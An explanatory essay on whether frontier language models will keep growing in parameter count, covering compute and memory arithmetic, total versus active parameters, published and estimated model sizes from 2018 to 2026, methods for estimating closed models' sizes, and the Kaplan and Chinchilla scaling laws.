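# Whether frontier language models will keep growing in parameter count

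## What parameters are and what they cost

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them little by little until the program becomes good at predicting what comes next in a huge body of writing. Developers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, so a "70B" model has about 70 billion. Among frontier models, meaning the most capable of their day, the count rose about a thousandfold between 2018 and 2020, apparently fell in 2023 and 2024, and rose again in 2025 and 2026. The fall is uncertain because the developers of most closed models do not publish sizes.

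Whether parameter counts will keep rising depends partly on what is being counted. A model can grow in one sense while it shrinks in another, so two people arguing about model size can easily be counting different things.

### From parameters to text

Language models read and write tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English.

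The model combines the tokens in a text with its parameters through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the extended text. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes through the model.

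A model that generates text one token at a time would have to reread the whole text at every step if it saved no intermediate results. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind, describes the standard remedy. The server stores some of these results (the "keys" and "values") for each token it has already processed, in what is called the KV cache. Answering then has two stages. In prefill, the model reads all the prompt's tokens in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it writes the reply one token after another. Some models work differently. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes diffusion, which generates all the tokens in one step and then refines them repeatedly.

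### Where the parameters sit

Almost all of today's language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar layers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. An embedding table at the bottom of the stack turns each token into its list, and a second table at the top turns the final list into scores for each possible next token. Each layer in between has two main parts. Attention updates a token's list using the tokens before it, while the feed-forward part processes each token separately. Both consist mostly of matrices, rectangular grids of parameters that multiply the token's list.

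The feed-forward part of each layer has more parameters than the attention part. *How To Scale Your Model* counts 8.5 billion feed-forward parameters in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 40 layers and a width of 5,120, compared with 4.2 billion in attention and 0.3 billion in the two vocabulary tables. The feed-forward share can be larger in bigger models. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and an inner feed-forward width of 28,672, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). Llama models have three feed-forward matrices per layer, so the feed-forward parts contain 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 × 80, or about 56 billion parameters, four fifths of the model.

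An early experiment at OpenAI helps explain why people summarize a model's size by its parameter count. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) held the parameter count roughly fixed, varied the shape of the network, and measured the loss, the standard measure of a model's error in predicting the next token. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Within reasonable limits, the loss depended heavily on the number of parameters and hardly at all on their arrangement.

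Researchers don't all count parameters the same way. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding tables because this gave cleaner trends, whereas the rival "Chinchilla" scaling laws of 2022 included them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. Including them changes the count by about 2% for a model the size of Llama 2 13B, and by much more for very small models.

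### Total and active parameters

The Llama models above are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token, so one parameter count is enough to describe their size. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which each layer holds many parallel feed-forward blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. Describing an MoE model takes two counts, total parameters (all those the model stores) and active parameters (those it uses to process one token).

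A model's total and active parameter counts can differ greatly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) breaks down the parameter counts of two MoE models that anyone can download. The larger has 116.8 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active ones, and the smaller has 20.9 billion and 3.6 billion. The larger model therefore stores 5.6 times as many parameters as the smaller but uses only 1.4 times as many on each token. Nearly all of the larger model's parameters (114.7 billion) are in the feed-forward blocks, which contain the experts.

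The active count can also exceed the stored count. Some experimental "looped" models send each token through the same layers several times. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) counts these layers again on each pass because each pass requires computation, even though the model stores them only once.

### Three rules of arithmetic

Most numbers people quote about the cost of a model come from three short formulas. All three are approximations, and each holds only under conditions that are easy to forget.

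**Running a model takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per active parameter per token,** one multiplication and one addition. A dense 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations per token. Although gpt-oss-120b has nine times as many total parameters as the dense Llama 2 13B, it needs only about 10 billion operations per token, less than half as many. Some sources count a multiplication and addition together as one operation, which halves their figures. Epoch AI, the research institute that supplies the data for Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, converts such figures to count the pair as two.

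This rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* calculates that in training this extra work equals the rest once the text is about 8 times as long as the model is wide. For a width of around 8,000, that is roughly 64,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length, by the same formula, the omitted work is about double what the rule counts. The omission hardly matters for a short chat, but it matters a lot when a model processes a large set of documents.

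**The number of operations needed to train a model is about 6 × active parameters × training tokens.** For each training token, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes 2 operations per active parameter. It then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about 4 operations per active parameter, because it needs two matrix multiplications where the forward pass needs one. One calculates the changes to the parameters, and the other passes the error down to the layer below. Together, the two passes take about 6 operations per active parameter for each token.

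Training a dense model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives a total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The same formula can be used to estimate the number of tokens from the compute. Meta gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the training budget of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

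For MoE models, the formula uses the active parameter count, so a model with more total parameters can take less computation to train. *ÜberWeb* (2026) estimates 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion total and 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The same table lists 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen3-8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens.

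Regulators use the formula too. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to models above certain amounts of training compute. The European Commission (2025) gives the factor-of-6 rule for dense transformers in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* and asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. A footnote there seems to misstate the condition on text length, requiring the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the guidelines cite for the formula, apply the condition to the model's width instead. As written, the footnote's condition rules out nothing, because a model with a billion parameters would meet it at any context length in use.

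The factor of 6 is too low for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model generates its own attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Because the model must generate each token before learning from it, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 8 operations per parameter per generated token, or 10 where the procedure also runs a reference model for comparison. As developers put more of their budget into this stage, a count of 6 per token will understate the total.

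**Storing a model takes total parameters × bytes per parameter.** Here the total count matters, since any parameter might be needed for the next token. A byte is 8 bits. For a 70-billion-parameter model:

| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 | 140 GB |
| 8 bits | 1 | 70 GB |
| 4 bits | 0.5 | 35 GB |

On a chip with 80 GB of memory, the 16-bit version does not fit, the 8-bit version fits with little to spare, and the 4-bit version leaves more than half of the memory free. Using fewer bits per parameter, called quantization, rounds each number more coarsely without changing the parameter count.

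OpenAI stored the expert weights in its gpt-oss release at 4.25 bits each. If the remaining 2.1 billion parameters are at 16 bits, the rule gives a file size of about 60.7 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB), close to the published 60.8 GiB.

The rule covers only the parameters, and a server also needs room for the KV cache. For Llama 2 13B, whose parameters take 26 GB at 16 bits, How To Scale Your Model calculates a cache of 6.7 GB for a single text of 8,192 tokens, so four such texts at once need about as much memory as the parameters. Llama 2 was not designed for long texts, and later designs shrink the cache considerably. Training needs far more memory. For a dense model of this size, the textbook suggests 40 GB for parameters, 100 GB for the running statistics that guide the updates, and around 2.5 TB for intermediate results.

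### Four meanings of "bigger"

Under these rules, one model can be both bigger and smaller than another, depending on the measure. In this invented example, Model A is dense and gives short answers, while Model B is an MoE model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it replies. The tokens per answer include the prompt.

| | Model A | Model B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 100 billion | 600 billion | 6 times |
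| Active parameters | 100 billion | 20 billion | one fifth |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 30 trillion | 3 times |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 40% less |
| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times |
| Compute per answer | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 2 times |

Model B needs six times the storage of Model A but uses a fifth of the computation on each token. It took less compute to train, but each answer takes twice the computation because it generates many more tokens. Whether models grew from A to B therefore depends on the measure. Total parameters and compute per answer increased, while active parameters and training compute decreased.

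The number of operations also doesn't translate directly into money. Ma and Patterson list MoE designs and reasoning models as two separate trends that make answering more expensive. MoE experts take up memory and require chips to exchange more data, while long reasoning slows the answer and enlarges the KV cache. A FLOP count doesn't properly reflect either set of effects.

### What the question is

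The main evidence that more parameters make a model better comes from scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error, or loss, from its size, its training data and the compute used in training. Kaplan and colleagues fitted one in which the loss of a model with plenty of data is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters outside the embedding tables. Doubling N therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. If the formula kept holding, halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take roughly nine thousand times as many.

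"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found a similar curve for data. For a large model short of training text, doubling the number of tokens cut the loss by about 6%. So even in the paper that did most to encourage very large models, parameters were one of several things a developer could spend a bigger budget on.

A developer can add experts to a model and raise its total parameter count without changing its active count, so forecasts of whether frontier models will keep growing need to treat the two counts separately. Another question is whether improvements in the models will come mostly from something other than size, such as more training data, longer reasoning, or several models working on the same problem.

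## How large frontier models have been, and how undisclosed sizes are estimated

Until 2022 the leading developers usually published the parameter counts of their language models. OpenAI stopped with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their main Claude and Gemini models. Since 2025 most of the large published counts have come from makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count.

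### Sizes from 2018 to 2026

In this table, "disclosed" means the developer gave the figure, "estimated" means an outsider worked it out by a method others can check, and "rumoured" means the figure has no source anyone can check. A dash means that the developer has not published an active parameter count, or that the source for the total does not give one.

| Date | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Status |
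|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 (OpenAI) | 117 million | all (dense) | Disclosed |
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | all (dense) | Disclosed |
| 2021 | Switch Transformer (Google) | 1.6 trillion | – | Disclosed |
| 2022 | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | all (dense) | Disclosed |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | about 1.8 trillion | – | Rumoured |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | about 200 billion | – | Estimated |
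| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | about 400 billion | – | Estimated |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | all (dense) | Disclosed |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Disclosed |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 5 to 7 trillion | – | Rumoured |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Disclosed |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 3 trillion | – | Disclosed (a remark by Elon Musk) |
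| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max-Preview (Alibaba) | over 1 trillion | – | Disclosed |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | – | Estimated |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | – | Disclosed |
| 2026 | LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | 1.6 trillion | – | Disclosed |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Disclosed |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | – | Disclosed |

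Parameter counts are most reliable for open-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, saying that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time (Kimi, 2026). The announcement left out the active parameter count, which Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists as 104 billion. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), an outside paper that examined the released configuration, lists the same total and active counts. The figures for the model's predecessor come from Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025).

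Kimi K3 overtook LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which had shared the lead in China at 1.6 trillion parameters, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*, a syndicated story from July 2026. The Chinese developer MiniMax was working on a model with 2.7 trillion parameters for release as early as the third quarter of 2026, according to the same story. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* mentions an MoE model with 2.4 trillion parameters, previewed three days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Outside China, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with 1 trillion parameters, at the end of October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

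Two rows in the table rely only on the developer's statements. ITC.ua's *Alibaba introduces Qwen-3 AI with 1 trillion parameters* reports that Alibaba announced Qwen3-Max-Preview as having over a trillion parameters but did not release the weights. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a 3-trillion-parameter model and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. This counts as disclosure because he was describing his own company's models, though a spoken remark is weaker evidence than a technical report. The table omits Musk's figures for Anthropic's Claude models because they are a competitor's unverified claims.

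The evidence for rumoured figures is even weaker. ITC.ua repeats the range of 5 to 7 trillion parameters for GPT-4.5, qualified with "probably", but cites no source. The figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 is much better known, and analysts often treat it as settled, but OpenAI has never confirmed it. People measure the decline in model size during 2023 and 2024 from GPT-4 as the peak, so an error in this figure would change the estimated decline.

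The table also mixes two kinds of model. Switch Transformer, a very sparse research model from 2021, had 1.6 trillion total parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3. Five years later, the largest Chinese open-weight models had only just matched it. The trend can therefore look like a smooth rise or a long plateau, depending on whether Switch Transformer is included.

### Estimates from speed and price

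Users can estimate a closed model's undisclosed parameter count from its speed and price. Both depend on size, since a bigger model needs more computation and memory traffic for each token. Erdil (2024) used this method in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* to estimate the sizes of two closed models for Epoch AI.

He first compared OpenAI's models with one another. The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. Its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, cost $30 and generated at most about 55 tokens per second. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o cost $10 and generated 100 to 150 tokens per second. Because GPT-4o cost a sixth as much as GPT-4 and was at least 1.8 times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, it is probably much smaller than GPT-4.

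To estimate how much smaller, Erdil used an internal Epoch model of the cost of running GPT-4, and hypothetical smaller versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. The calculation gives each version's price per token at each writing speed. A version must be much smaller than GPT-4 to write comfortably faster than 100 tokens per second. Allowing for some markup over the cost of the chips, Erdil settled on about an eighth of GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters. That is 225 billion, which he rounded to about 200 billion, adding that the figure could easily be off by a factor of 2.

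Erdil's estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain, and he called it a guess. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought a company with a very well optimized setup might serve even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price and break even. He inferred that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was smaller by assuming that Anthropic charges well above its costs, and by noting that the speed hardly dropped when the prompt was 100,000 tokens long.

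These calculations depend on things outsiders don't know, including the chips, the number of requests served together, the precision of the stored weights and the profit margin. Assuming the weights are stored at 4 bits instead of 8 could alone change the size estimate by a factor of 2.

A bigger problem for the table is that speed is better evidence of active parameters than of total parameters. Erdil's imaginary copies are scaled-down versions of GPT-4 with the same sparsity. If GPT-4o was sparser than GPT-4, it could have run at the same speed with more total parameters. This is plausible, since DeepSeek-V3, released in the same month as Erdil's article, uses only 5.5% of its parameters on each token.

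Erdil's second line of evidence doesn't rely on guesses about costs. The best open-weight models at the end of 2024 were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B. Both are dense, and both scored better overall than the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many benchmarks. So by then a developer could beat GPT-4 with a much smaller model. Presumably OpenAI could too, though this doesn't show how small a model it chose.

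### Estimates from obscure facts

Another way to estimate a model's size is to test how much it has memorized. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) relies on a difference between skills and facts. Better training can fit the same reasoning ability into fewer parameters. But a model cannot work out the year a minor museum opened by reasoning, so if it can give the year, it must have stored it.

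Li cites experiments by other researchers in which language models stored between 2 and 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Storing an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits if the plausible range is 500 years. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could therefore hold at most about 220 million founding years, and only if it held nothing else. Counting everything a model has memorized would in principle reveal the smallest size it could be, but nobody can ask that many questions. Li instead asks a sample and compares the model's score with the scores of models whose sizes are public.

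The sample has 1,400 questions. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones, since a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't have. Another 557 come from the database Wikidata and are about facts such as founding years. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's subfield and one related paper, system, institution or co-author. Li added the last 97 by hand or from other sources.

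Li then sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty, with 200 in each, by putting them to six "landmark" models of increasing size. The smallest was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and the largest was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question's level is set by the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and the seventh level holds questions that none of the six answered correctly. He dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the total, reasoning that they were ambiguous. Another AI model marks the answers.

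On open-weight models the scores follow size closely. In the current version of the paper, Li fits a straight line to 93 models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + a constant

Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. A line fitted to this relationship accounts for 91% of the variation in scores between models. To estimate a closed model's size, Li gives it the same questions and finds the parameter count that corresponds to its score on the line.

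For MoE models, the paper uses total parameters, which explain 67% of the variation in scores among these models, compared with 41% for active parameters. This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts. The gap probably overstates the advantage of total parameters, because most of the MoE models tested first have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range limits how much of the variation in scores a fitted line can explain.

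Li checked the method by leaving out one open model at a time, refitting the line and predicting the missing model's size. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of 3. The worst misses were Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which was estimated at 490 billion parameters, seven times too many, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but was estimated at about 18 billion. Li derives a 90% interval from these errors, ranging from about a third of each estimate to about three times it.

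#### The first estimate and its correction

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread quickly on social media. Two outside researchers, whom Li credits in the revised version, then reran his code and found two problems.

One problem was in the scoring. The first version took off points for wrong answers, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero on the harder levels. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess wrongly more often. Raising their scores flattened the line relating score to model size, so the line reached a frontier model's score only at a much larger size.

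The researchers also found a problem with the questions, flagging 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because two or more scientists or places shared a name. After fixing both problems, they estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They didn't present this as the right answer, but took the drop from 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion as a sign that the method was too sensitive to choices its user has to make. The corrected line also fitted the open models somewhat worse than the original.

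The author agreed and replied with results for different combinations of penalty, flooring and reference models. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He conceded that he should have published a range and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The revised paper drops the penalty, so wrong answers and refusals both score zero, and removes 89 doubtful questions. Its new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, which is the range in the table above.

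#### How far to trust the revised numbers

The revision fixes the errors, but the estimates still depend heavily on the scoring rule. Li reports that changing the penalty for wrong answers hardly affects how well the line fits the open models, but moves the estimates for closed models by a factor of 2 or 3, depending on the developer. So we can't use the open models to determine which scoring rule is right. Li chose no penalty because it is the simplest rule, which is sensible but doesn't make the resulting size estimate for GPT-5.5 more likely to be correct.

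A doubling in size corresponds to only 4.8 percentage points on the fitted line, so anything else that shifts a model's score by 5 points will double or halve the size estimate. Refusals can shift the score by far more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. At the fifth level of difficulty, the older model declined to answer 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. If size alone explained the 21.5-point gap, Claude Sonnet 4 would be 22 times smaller than its predecessor. The estimates for Anthropic's Opus models are just as strange: 892 billion parameters for version 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the decline to refusals and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

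Reasoning before answering also raises scores. The average gain of 2.3 points is too small to matter, but DeepSeek V4-Pro gains 17.3 points, which on Li's line corresponds to a 12-fold increase in size even though the model's parameters are unchanged. His estimates for closed models use whichever version scored higher, with or without reasoning.

The sample also has few very large models to constrain the fitted line. The largest open model in it has 1.6 trillion parameters and the next largest have about 1 trillion, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 is three times the size of the largest model the method has been checked against. Kimi K3, with a published 2.8 trillion parameters, would make a good test. Musk's figure of 3 trillion for Grok already provides a weak one. It falls within Li's interval for Grok 4, which runs from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion around an estimate of 2.0 trillion, but an interval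 that wide would have contained almost any plausible answer.

Finally, the method assumes that closed developers trained their models on roughly the same kind of material as open developers did, and that models of a given size recall about as many facts now as they did two years ago. Li finds no significant change over time in how much open models of a given size recall, but outsiders cannot check either assumption for closed models.

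### Estimates from memorized classics

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, also measures memory, but uses famous texts instead of quiz questions. Texts such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution are so widely copied that every large training set must contain them many times. He reasons that because all models were trained on these texts, differences in how well they memorized them should come mainly from size.

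The test gives a model a short fragment from one of 37 such texts and asks for the next word. The fragments come in six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens, with 100 fragments of each length per text. Nikolić puts each fragment to the model in five wordings and counts it as correct if any reply is right. Four recent, obscure texts serve as a baseline for how well the model predicts ordinary prose it hasn't memorized. Testing one model takes 123,000 queries and produces 444 numbers, one with the baseline subtracted and one without for each combination of text and length.

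He turns these numbers into a size in two ways. The first uses principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination of many measurements that varies most from one case to the next. This gives each model a single score, z. Using 19 dense open-weight models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters, Nikolić fits the curve

size in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

When he left out each of the 19 models in turn, the curve always predicted the missing one to within a factor of 2. He therefore halves every estimate and treats the result as a lower bound.

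The second method compares models in pairs. If a closed model beats a dense model of known size consistently enough across the 37 texts, Nikolić concludes that the closed model is larger. Among the 19 dense models, this conclusion was right about nine times in ten. A model's final lower bound is the higher of the two methods' results.

The curve gives 866 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, so the lower bound is 433 billion. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all get exactly 405 billion because of a limit in the method. The pairwise test can't return a size larger than the largest model in the comparison, and the two largest dense models there are both versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The upper end of the curve therefore also depends on that single underlying model from Meta.

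#### Why the bounds can be far too low

All the reference models are dense, while most large models are now mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only a small part of their parameters to predict each word. Nikolić argues that an MoE model can therefore do no better than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so the result is a valid lower bound on the model's size, though useless as an estimate.

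He tried this on 16 open-weight MoE models. None of the bounds exceeded the true total, but some were much closer to it than others. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro and Kimi K2.5 both have about a trillion parameters, and their bounds were 111 billion and 405 billion respectively. For WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion parameters, the curve gave 302 billion, and only the halving brought the bound below the true total, to 151 billion. So the rule that an MoE model can't look bigger than it is has held up so far only with the halving as a safety margin.

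The results don't support Nikolić's suggestion that OpenAI may have stopped adding parameters and concentrated on other improvements. He bases it on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all getting a lower bound of 111 billion parameters, but models with the same lower bound could easily have very different sizes. MiMo-V2-Pro got the same bound, and its total parameter count is nine times that. The test also requires reasoning to be switched off, which rules out OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro models, and Nikolić left out some others because they cost too much to query.

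### Where the estimates meet

The table compares results for seven of the larger closed models that have undergone more than one of these tests. Asterisks mark estimates made by finding the model's published score on Li's line.

| Model | Speed and price (Erdil) | Obscure facts (Li, revised) | Memorized classics (Nikolić) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 200 billion | about 390 billion* | at least 111 billion |
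| GPT-4.1 | – | 2.2 trillion | at least 111 billion |
| GPT-5.3 | – | 1.1 trillion | at least 217 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 1.1 trillion | at least 111 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | about 50 billion* | at least 405 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 766 billion | at least 405 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.6 trillion | at least 433 billion |

Most rows are consistent, but this is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because one column holds only lower bounds and another has an interval spanning a factor of 10. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4, for which even the top of Li's interval would be about 160 billion parameters, far below Nikolić's lower bound. Nikolić's figure is more believable here because the model refused most of the harder quiz questions, and a model is less likely to refuse to finish a line from *Alice in Wonderland*.

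GPT-4.1 probably has the opposite problem. It almost always guesses when it doesn't have the right answer to a hard question, and Li's revised scoring gives full credit for correct guesses without penalizing wrong ones. The table is therefore not good evidence that GPT-4.1 was twice the size of GPT-5.4.

None of the three methods gives an active parameter count. Serving speed comes closest, but Erdil used it to estimate total parameters by assuming that the newer models had the same proportions as GPT-4.

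### How much of the fall is certain

Among dense models with disclosed sizes, the largest had 540 billion parameters in 2022 (PaLM) and 405 billion in 2024 (Llama 3.1). That is a fall of a quarter, though the two models come from different companies. The ninefold fall usually described for 2023 and 2024 is based on a rumoured size for GPT-4 (1.8 trillion) and an estimated size for GPT-4o (200 billion).

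Li's scores can be used as a separate check on the ninefold figure, though he doesn't use them this way. GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%. On his line, those scores correspond to about 620 billion and 390 billion parameters, which would make GPT-4 only 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o. The intervals are wide enough that GPT-4 could still have had 1.8 trillion parameters and GPT-4o 200 billion, or that the two models could have been the same size.

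OpenAI probably cut the number of active parameters substantially. A sixfold price cut together with a large gain in speed is hard to explain by better chips and lower margins alone, and the open-weight models of 2024 show that GPT-4's level of performance no longer required a giant model. The evidence is not enough to determine whether the total parameter count fell by a factor of 9, or by a factor of 2 with a sparser design making up the difference.

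The rise since then is much better documented, at least for total parameters. The largest open-weight models went from DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion in December 2024 to Kimi K2's 1 trillion in July 2025 and Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion a year later, about a fourfold increase in 19 months. The developers disclosed these counts, and the model files can be downloaded. But the counts come from only a few companies. Moonshot claims that its Kimi models held the record for open models for nine of the twelve months before K3. The counts also don't quite track the frontier, since Moonshot says K3 trails the best closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

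Active parameter counts have followed a different trend from total counts. The highest disclosed active count is still that of PaLM, a 2022 model that used all 540 billion of its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion and Kimi K2 uses 32 billion. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3 had in 2020, but it uses about 60% as many for each token.

Some new models have more total parameters than their predecessors but the same number of active ones, while others have more of both. South Korea's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers raised the number of experts from 192 to 256 compared with the previous version while keeping the active count at 33 billion. Between Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, the total grew 2.8 times and the active count 3.25 times, so K3 is slightly less sparse than K2.

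The evidence that closed models have grown is suggestive. On Li's line, GPT-5.5 is between seven and eight times the size of GPT-4, but this ratio depends on the same slope and scoring rule as the estimates, and the outside researchers' correction would make it smaller. Musk's remarks about Grok also suggest growth, from 3 trillion parameters to a planned 6 trillion.

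## How a training budget is divided between parameters and data

Meta used about 120 times as much computation to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Both models are dense, so by the factor-of-6 rule the increase is the product of a 2.3-fold growth in parameters and a 52-fold growth in training tokens. Most of the increase went into data, although the leading research in 2020 had recommended putting most of it into parameters.

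### The case for very large models

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that, for a training budget C, the best number of parameters N grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens D in proportion to C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the budget should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues also advised ending training well before the loss stopped falling, because on the same budget a large model stopped early beat a small model trained until its loss levelled off.

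Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 1.7 training tokens per parameter, DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) had 1.1, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion parameters, the largest dense model of its time) had 0.5. If Meta had scaled up from GPT-3 by the same rule, it would have used its 2024 training budget to train a dense model with nearly 6 trillion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

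### The Chinchilla experiments

DeepMind reopened the question with a much larger set of experiments. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of a budget in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
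- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against size, the loss at each budget forms a valley, and its lowest point marks the best size. Researchers call these curves IsoFLOP profiles.
- They fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

The formula has become the standard way to think about the trade-off:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text can't be predicted with certainty. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens, D. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. With a fixed compute budget C ≈ 6ND, reducing one penalty increases the other. The sum is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so if α and β are about equal, the best model size and the best number of tokens both grow roughly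 as the square root of the budget.

In all three methods, the optimal parameter count grew roughly as the square root of the training budget, with exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With ten times the budget, the model should therefore be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter.

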